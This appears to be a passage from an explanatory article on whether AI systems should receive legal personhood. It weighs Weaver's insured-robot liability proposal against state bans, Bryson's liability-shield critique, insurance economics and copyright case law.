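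The directive would not help the other driver in the deer case, because a car that drives as well as a good human driver is probably not defective. National traffic law might help. Under a French law of 1985, for example, the driver or keeper of a vehicle involved in an accident cannot avoid paying a victim by arguing that events were beyond their control, and an insurer normally pays. France thus closed much of the gap that Weaver worried about, decades before self-driving cars and without making the car a person.

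### American states that rule it out

In the United States, state laws against AI personhood differ in wording and reach. Idaho's law, in force since July 2022, says that AI "shall not be granted personhood", and applies the same rule to animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024, Utah forbade government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, animals, plants, land and bodies of water. The Idaho and Utah laws group AI with animals and parts of nature, which suggests that campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals worried legislators at least as much as insurance for self-driving cars.

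Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, covers only AI and is more detailed. It would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or managing a company. It would also make humans and companies responsible for the harm AI systems cause, which directly contradicts Weaver's liability rule. The bill went to a House committee that autumn and will lapse unless both chambers pass it by the end of 2026, when the legislative session closes.

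The laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah are ordinary statutes, so a later legislature could repeal them or make an exception, for example for insured delivery robots. Until then, they mainly prevent courts and officials from recognising an AI as a person on their own initiative. Weaver had not asked them to do that.

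## Does Joanna Bryson's criticism defeat Weaver's version?

Bryson's criticism only partly defeats Weaver's version. In 2017 Joanna Bryson and two legal scholars warned that people would use robots with legal personhood to avoid paying for harm. This is a strong objection to the broader wording of Weaver's 2014 liability rule, which would stop a victim from suing even a careless owner. It is much weaker against his 2018 version, which leaves people liable for their own mistakes. A more serious problem for Weaver may be that the changes that would make his rule fair to victims would work just as well if the robot were not a legal person.

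Bryson wrote *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) with two lawyers, Mihailis Diamantis of Iowa and Tom Grant of Cambridge. The article records equal contributions, but Bryson (2018) wrote in *How do we hold AI itself accountable?* that the lawyers "had way more influence on the paper than I did". The article responds to the European Parliament's resolution on electronic persons, and its reference list does not include Weaver. The list also omits Solum's 1992 essay, so Weaver's absence is weak evidence of what the three thought of him.

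### Common ground with Weaver

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant start from nearly the same premises as Weaver. They treat legal personhood as a fiction that a legal system adopts when it is useful, so a legislature can grant it to a robot without believing that the robot resembles a human being. They also think lawmakers can divide it up and should specify each right and duty separately. Otherwise, an entity's legal status can remain unclear. The founding states of the Bank for International Settlements gave it an unusual mixture of international and Swiss legal status in 1930, and some 70 years later an arbitral tribunal still had to work out what kind of legal person it was.

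Bryson and her co-authors would judge any new legal person by whether recognising it serves the purposes of the law, and would put human beings first if equally weighty moral rights conflicted. They openly call this speciesism. Weaver's test is, if anything, more human-centred, because it gives no weight to a machine's own interests.

But they focus more than Weaver does on whether a right or duty would work in practice. Ecuador's constitution gives rights to nature, which cannot go to court, so it also lets anyone in the country sue on nature's behalf. In 2011 private citizens used this rule to stop a road expansion that was damaging a watershed. Similarly, a robot's duty to pay for harm helps a victim only if the victim can sue the robot and the robot has money.

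The three authors say a full assessment would consider the possible rights and duties one at a time. They do not attempt this because their main aim was to "raise a cautionary flag", so they never consider a short list that includes compulsory insurance, as Weaver's does.

### Liability shields and the Tin Council

Their main worry is that people would use robots as liability shields. If the law held robots responsible instead of their owners, owners would have a reason to give robots the work most likely to end in a lawsuit. People already use companies this way. Courts can sometimes pierce the veil, or hold the people behind a company liable, but they rarely do. Even Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, legal scholars who defended the economic reasons for veil piercing, wrote in 1985 that, like lightning, it is "rare, severe, and unprincipled".

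The main precedent in the article is the collapse of the International Tin Council, which a group of states had set up to manage the tin market. According to the article, the states used it to try to corner that market. The Council ran up large debts and could not pay them after the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors tried to recover the money from the member states, but in 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the debts were the Council's alone. Parliament had given the Council the legal capacities of a company, and the judges found no rule in English or international law that made its members liable for its debts. The creditors could only hope for a diplomatic solution. The states settled the following year for £182.5 million, well short of the claims.

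This precedent fits Weaver's proposal imperfectly. The Council's creditors had chosen to deal with it and could have asked the states for guarantees. Someone hit by a falling drone has no such choice, so the case may understate the danger. On the other hand, the judges were constrained because the law did not address the issue, whereas Weaver was asking for a new statute, which could specify in one sentence when an owner must pay. His 2014 article, however, is unclear on this point.

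Bryson, Diamantis and Grant think a robot could be worse than a company in one respect. A company has people running it, but an advanced robot might act with nobody directing it, and it is unclear who would then defend it in court. The law could make its creators put money into an account for it, but the money could run out. A person who cannot pay may still have to apologise or go to jail, and neither means much for a robot.

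Weaver has a good answer to part of this, because his robots would be insured. American liability insurers normally have to defend the people they insure as well as pay claims against them, so the drone would have a lawyer. But the insurer would pay claims only up to the policy limit.

### Who pays the missing $150,000?

In a hypothetical case, a retailer's autonomous delivery drone with $100,000 of insurance falls on a cyclist and causes $250,000 of harm. The retailer could afford to pay the $150,000 that the policy does not cover, and the manufacturer did nothing wrong.

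| Rule | The retailer skipped maintenance | Nobody made a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law | Cyclist gets $250,000; retailer pays the missing $150,000 | Cyclist gets nothing |
| Owner liable even without fault | Cyclist gets $250,000; retailer pays the missing $150,000 | Cyclist gets $250,000; retailer pays the missing $150,000 |
| Weaver's broader wording (2014) | Cyclist gets $100,000 and bears the missing $150,000 | Cyclist gets $100,000 and bears the missing $150,000 |
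| Weaver's later account (2018) | Cyclist gets $250,000; retailer pays the missing $150,000 | Cyclist gets $100,000 and bears the missing $150,000 |

If the retailer was careless, the 2014 wording moves $150,000 of the loss from the retailer to the cyclist. This is the liability shield that Bryson, Diamantis and Grant describe, and the evasion of responsibility that Brian Sherwood Jones had warned about. The 2018 account removes this shield.

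If nobody was careless, the result depends on which law Weaver's rule replaces. The cyclist is $100,000 better off than under ordinary negligence law, but $150,000 worse off than if owners were liable without fault. A few states, including New Jersey and Minnesota, have old statutes that make an aircraft's owner liable for damage on the ground even if the owner was careful. If those statutes cover delivery drones, victims there would receive less under Weaver's rule.

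Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should robots be granted the status of legal personhood?* (2017) criticises Bryson and her co-authors for neglecting this kind of comparison. Companies can already try to avoid liability for autonomous machines, for instance by arguing that the accident was unforeseeable. A legislature that wanted to make robots legal persons would at least have to decide who pays, so doing nothing could be worse than granting personhood. The blog's author suspects that other reforms would be better than either, but the criticism is fair. In the last column of the table, the law that leaves the cyclist with nothing is the one most American states would probably apply.

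### Would better insurance solve the problem?

The best reply on Weaver's behalf is to strengthen the insurance. Without contradicting his five items, a legislature could require much higher cover, let insurers charge more for riskier machines, and state clearly that owners remain liable for their own fault.

The amount matters for safety as well as compensation. Economists call someone who cannot pay a court award judgment-proof. Kovac (2021), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, uses a model by Steven Shavell to explain why such people take too little care. In the model, spending x on precautions leaves a probability p(x) of an accident causing harm h. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h, but a person whose assets y are less than h will minimise x + p(x)y, and so will spend too little on precautions.

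Under Weaver's rule the policy limit replaces y. Suppose a $150 part would reduce the drone's risk of this accident by one in a thousand. The part prevents an average of $250 of harm, so it is worth buying. But it saves the insurer only $100, so the retailer will not buy it even if the insurer passes on the whole saving. If the cover were $250,000, the premium could fall by $250 and the retailer would buy the part. Premiums that rise with risk are therefore not enough on their own, and they work less well if the insurer cannot see how careful the owner is.

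Higher cover has limits too. In a paper on the economics of AI personhood, Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many of them, each with little money (abstract in Solum, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). Requiring minimum capital for each entity then gives victims little protection. Weaver's scheme would divide cover this way from the start, because each machine has its own policy. A retailer with 1,000 drones might have $100 million of cover in total, but the cyclist could claim only $100,000 of it.

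Zucca also notes that many AI entities run on the same model, so one defect can cause harm across all of them at once. Insurers depend on accidents being mostly unrelated, and a bad software update that brought down hundreds of drones in a day would break that assumption. A legislature could require one large policy for the whole fleet, but the retailer would be the natural party to hold it, not any of the drones.

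### What would personhood add?

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, considers an AI system that has duties but no property in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020). He writes that if a central fund paid the system's debts, the arrangement would be close to compulsory insurance and personality "would be a mere formality". He accepts that a legislature could create such persons to fill a real gap in liability, but he thinks the gaps are often overstated and that producers and users would be more likely to benefit.

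The formality has one function in Weaver's scheme. Ordinary liability insurance pays only if the insured party is liable, and there may be no liable party when nobody has made a mistake. Making the drone liable gives the insurer something to pay for. But a statute can order the insurer to pay without this step. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act of 2018 does this for cars. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable to the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The Act therefore covers the case Weaver cared about most without ever making the car a defendant.

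More recent proposals also keep people responsible. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) recommends traceable code, strict duties of oversight and compulsory financial security. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes treating AI systems as agents that are not persons and attributing their actions to identifiable human principals.

One argument for personhood is that it might influence how the AI itself behaves. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* suggests that an AI agent with its own goals would need money or computing power to pursue them, so a law that threatened those assets could give it a reason to behave. This argument is stronger now than it would have been in 2014, since AI agents can carry out long tasks and make purchases on their own. But it gives Weaver's proposal little support, because his list gives robots no assets that a court could threaten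 to take away.

### Contracts, authorship and childcare

Legal personhood for AI is least necessary for contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that 49 states have adopted, software can already form a contract for the people or companies using it, even if no human reviewed what it did. A shopper therefore could not refuse to pay for groceries just because a program ordered them. Weaver's article, published 15 years after the model law, does not mention it.

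Courts can also deal with the hard questions that autonomous software raises when something goes wrong. Chesterman cites a 2020 Singapore case in which trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The court asked what the programmer had known and intended, and did not need to treat either program as a person.

Weaver correctly predicted that work a machine makes alone would be free for anyone to copy. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, and upheld the refusal to register a picture whose only listed author was a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. People who use AI can still claim copyright in what they contribute themselves. Another federal court had ruled in 2022 that a patent's inventor must also be human.

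Congress can change this without making machines legal persons. In 1988 Britain gave the copyright in computer-generated works to whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for creating them. Chesterman explains that such laws generally give shorter protection than human authors receive, and that the owner has no right to be named as the author. This is close to what Weaver wanted, except that the machine gets no credit.

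Guardianship is the strongest case for personhood, because a guardian has to be a person. But Weaver's argument assumes that custody passes to the babysitter whenever a parent goes out. In ordinary American law, the parent keeps legal custody and the sitter has a duty to take care of the child. A state could license robot nannies, require testing and insurance, and define when it is reasonable for a parent to rely on one, all without making them legal persons. A guardian, however, may also have to consent to a child's medical treatment and may be punished for neglect. If a robot guardian failed, a court could remove it and the insurer could pay, but nobody would be personally answerable. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's criticism is strongest here, though they do not discuss childcare.

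### Borrowing rights from people and companies

In Cato Unbound's *Much Ado about Robots* (2018), the American law professor Ryan Calo admits that he too had "imagined grafting people rights onto machines". He gave up the idea because the law makes deep assumptions about human biology. For example, if an AI could claim both the right to reproduce and the right to vote, it could create any number of voters in an instant by copying itself.

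The copying problem is a good argument against giving machines the rights of citizens. It does not depend on Calo's forecast that AI was at least a century away from matching all of human cognition, which now looks far too cautious. Weaver made a similar argument about Sophia, and his own list includes neither of the rights that Calo describes.

Lisa Siraganian (2026), in *Two Problems with Personhood*, makes an objection that applies more directly to Weaver. She argues that newer claims to personhood, including those for AI, descend from the legal person that Anglo-American law created for companies. That model put rights before responsibilities. In the United States, constitutional amendments meant for formerly enslaved people even came to protect companies. Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, likewise compares robot rights to corporate rights,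 and argues that corporate rights have mainly weakened workers, consumers and voters.

Weaver could reply that his list includes two duties, and that he had already conceded that corporate personhood went too far. But someone other than the AI buys the insurance, the insurer pays, and the owner gets the protection from lawsuits.

In *Tool or Colleague?*, adapted from the same 2026 book, Siraganian distinguishes two kinds of argument for new legal persons. Some people want to give rivers or trees a place in court to achieve an end, such as protecting the environment. Others start from how people interact with AI and conclude that the law must treat it accordingly. Weaver makes both kinds of argument. His usefulness test is the first kind, but he also wrote in Slate that if people deal with robots "like they are real people", the law should recognise this. Siraganian's criticism is a good reason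 to drop the second argument, since people can talk to a car without the law having to treat it as a person. Weaver could still rely on the usefulness test, but he would have to show that personhood is more useful than the alternatives.

Bryson has not softened her position. In May 2026 she published a blog post titled *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, part of which addresses readers who believe that they are, or have, an AI person. The title adds democracy to her criticism, which in the 2017 article was mostly about courts and compensation. The objection about democracy applies much better to a robot citizen that can vote than to an insured delivery drone.
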